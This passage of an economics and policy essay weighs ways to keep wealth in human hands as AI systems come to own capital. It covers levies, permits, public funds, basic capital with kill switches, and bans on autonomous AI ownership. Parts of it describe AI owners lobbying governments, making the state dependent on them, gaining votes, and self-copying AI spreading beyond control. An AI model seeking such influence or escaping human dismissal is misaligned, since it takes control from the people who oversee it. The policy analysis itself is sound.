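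A small tax haven could defeat the tax even if no more wealth moved there. If a tenth of AI-owned wealth in the first worked example is beyond the reach of every tax office and the rest pays a 4% levy, the untaxed part overtakes the taxed part after about 55 years. With a 19% levy, this takes less than 12 years. A high rate therefore needs almost complete international agreement from the start, while a low rate gives governments decades to find the untaxed wealth.

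Trammell and Patel think taxing natural resources would do too little to limit inequality, even though land can't be moved to avoid a tax, because the tax can't raise more than the roughly 5% of income that resources earn. The tax looks better as a way of guaranteeing an amount. After 38 years in the first worked example, 5% of all income would be about 200 times what humanity earns today, before allowing for higher land and energy prices.

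### Spending rules and permits

Governments could also slow the growth of AI-owned wealth directly. Trammell and Patel consider a minimum spending rule for individual owners, like the one foundations already face. If the state confiscated any required spending that an owner failed to make, the rule would work like a 100% tax on saving above some limit, though politicians would not have to call it a tax.

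To close the gap in the first worked example, AI owners would have to spend an extra 20% of their wealth every year. Humans would keep 95% of all wealth and be 43 times richer after 38 years, the same as with no rule. The 19% levy preserves the same share but makes humans 63 times richer, because they receive the money instead of AI owners spending it. AI owners might also spend the extra money on computing, which would push up energy prices. As Trammell and Patel point out, some owners would try to count research as spending, although it builds future wealth.

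People might need the opposite rule. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments may have to limit how fast the poorest people spend, so that they don't use up the assets that they and their heirs will have to live on forever.

Larsen and colleagues would instead limit how many machines anyone can build. In "Plan A", the scenario they prefer, countries confine AI-run industry to special zones, cap the production of robots and computing power, and auction the permits. Citizens receive the revenue as a dividend. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit costs about $200,000. Selling every permit at that price would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each American.

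Growiec and colleagues note that permits are harder to evade than taxes, because owners have to pay before they build. But the cap lets production quadruple every year, far faster than any growth in the worked example, so the cap alone would not stop dilution. A government that wanted to protect the human share could tighten the cap or sell permits only to human-owned firms.

### Who controls the capital

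A tax can give people income without giving them any say over the machines that produce it. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they offer:

- **Philanthropy** offers none. Robot owners give money to everyone else because other owners expect them to. A shock or a new bargain among the owners could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.
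- **Universal basic income** gives people control only through their votes for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms within their borders. The state must go on supporting people it no longer needs, and firms must go on obeying the state.
- **A sovereign wealth fund**, or state-owned investment fund, makes the state a shareholder. It can vote on how a firm is run and collect dividends even if the firm moves abroad.
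- **Universal basic capital** gives each citizen shares of her own, so she can vote and collect dividends without going through the state.
- **Basic capital with kill switches** also gives each citizen a device that can direct, shut down or even destroy particular equipment.

Trammell and Ho include the last proposal to show how far the principle could go. They warn that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure would carry immense risks if done badly. The switches would give people something like the power to strike, but dilution would weaken them too. Even if people had switches for every machine that existed at the start of the worked example, and none wore out, those machines would make up only about one part in 4,100 of all wealth after 38 years. To remain effective, the right would also have to cover new machines, including those owned by AI systems.

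Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of scattered shareholders could, even though each person would have less individual control. The fund could also invest in private firms that small savers can't reach.

People could buy shares with a basic income, so Trammell and Ho ask why the state should give them shares instead of cash. One reason is that people used to living on wages might save too little. Another is that widely held capital may protect everyone, including people who would have preferred cash, from a few very powerful owners. Growiec and colleagues add that citizens must not be able to sell their basic capital or accumulate other people's, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. They also argue that shares have an advantage over basic income because they rise in value with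 the capital stock and need no indexing. This helps people keep up with AI owners only if the shares cover the capital that AI systems own.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would address part of this problem. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their shares into a public fund, and new companies would owe the tax when their AI sales reached $200 million a year. If AI systems owned such companies and every new one paid the tax, the public would keep half of each company, however fast it grew. But an AI that used its models only for its own projects might never reach the sales threshold.

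Tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah likes taxes paid in shares because they give the government the same interest as other investors. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026), he argues that a company could then no longer report large profits to shareholders and none to the tax authorities. Critics of the Sanders bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI firms abroad. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but that the general idea had supporters in the industry. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) reports that OpenAI had proposed a national fund in April that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth.

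Sanders estimates that his fund would hold $7 trillion and could pay each American more than $1,000 a year. Alaska's oil fund paid residents $1,000 each in 2025, down from $3,284 in 2022. The state's politicians set the amount each year, so Alaskans who want a larger dividend have to win a political argument, even though the fund already has the money.

### The vote as a guarantee

The vote guarantees no particular amount, but it lets people create and repair the other guarantees. As long as the vote keeps its full force, people lose little by waiting. If voters did nothing until the human share had fallen to 1% and then introduced the 4% levy, that share would return to 10% of all wealth in about three and a half years, because AI-owned wealth would by then be so much larger than human wealth.

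Waiting is dangerous because people's votes may lose influence. AI owners would have had 38 years to lobby and to make the state depend on them, and AI systems might have gained votes. People would notice at once if the government cut a promised income or took a reserved field, but they could lose political influence without noticing, because elections would go ahead as usual.

The other guarantees also need political support, since a parliament that can promise 1% of all income can repeal the promise. If a public fund received a share of AI companies early, AI owners would have to take that share away from people, whereas they would only have to resist a tax. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, sees a contradiction in expecting property rights to last indefinitely while calling for heavy taxes on wealth, which he regards as a mild way of overriding those rights. People who taxed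 AI owners to protect human property would need to persuade those owners that the tax was compatible with property rights.

### Preventing AI systems from becoming owners

Beren Millidge proposes forbidding AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human direction. People could still use agents for limited tasks such as running a business process or organising an event. Only humans would pursue long-term goals, so no AI could build up a fortune of its own.

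Millidge thinks companies would lose little under this rule, because they want systems that follow instructions. One critic replied that AI systems, like employees, will be worth more if they can work toward distant goals. If so, every company and country would be tempted to relax the rule, and those that did might grow faster than the rest.

In the first worked example, a ban would not make people poorer as long as their own wealth still grew 10% a year. They would be 43 times richer after 38 years and would own everything, but they would have no AI-owned wealth to tax. A 4% levy would make them 281 times richer if governments could collect it, and a ban could match that only if human-owned wealth grew about 15% a year. If governments can't collect the levy, the ban is safer.

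A ban on legal ownership would be easier to pass than a ban on independent AI, but easier to get around. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* tries to close the most obvious loophole by also forbidding AI systems to serve as officers, directors or managers of companies. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) finds that an AI can't currently set up a corporation without legal persons to oversee it, though it might in theory create a limited liability company with no members. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that managing someone else's property can quickly turn into holding it, and suggests the law should perhaps let AI systems do no more than pay limited expenses for their users. Enforcement would depend on regular checks that a human still received the profits and could dismiss the AI.

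AI Frontiers argues that broad bans on AI personhood could backfire by making it harder to give highly capable AI systems a reason to obey the law. A powerful enough AI might accumulate wealth even without legal status. The article suggests that narrower rules, such as banning AI systems from voting or from accessing bank accounts and the stock market, would better address the danger of their gaining too much influence. It also warns that broad bans could be difficult to undo.

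Millidge does not expect even a strict ban to last forever. He thinks researchers, criminals or commercial pressure will eventually produce independent AI systems, and some of these will spread like a cancer. The ban would give people time to build defences and, in the much longer run, to merge with machines. If it failed before then, people who had relied on it alone would have no levy, public fund or reserved land to fall back on.
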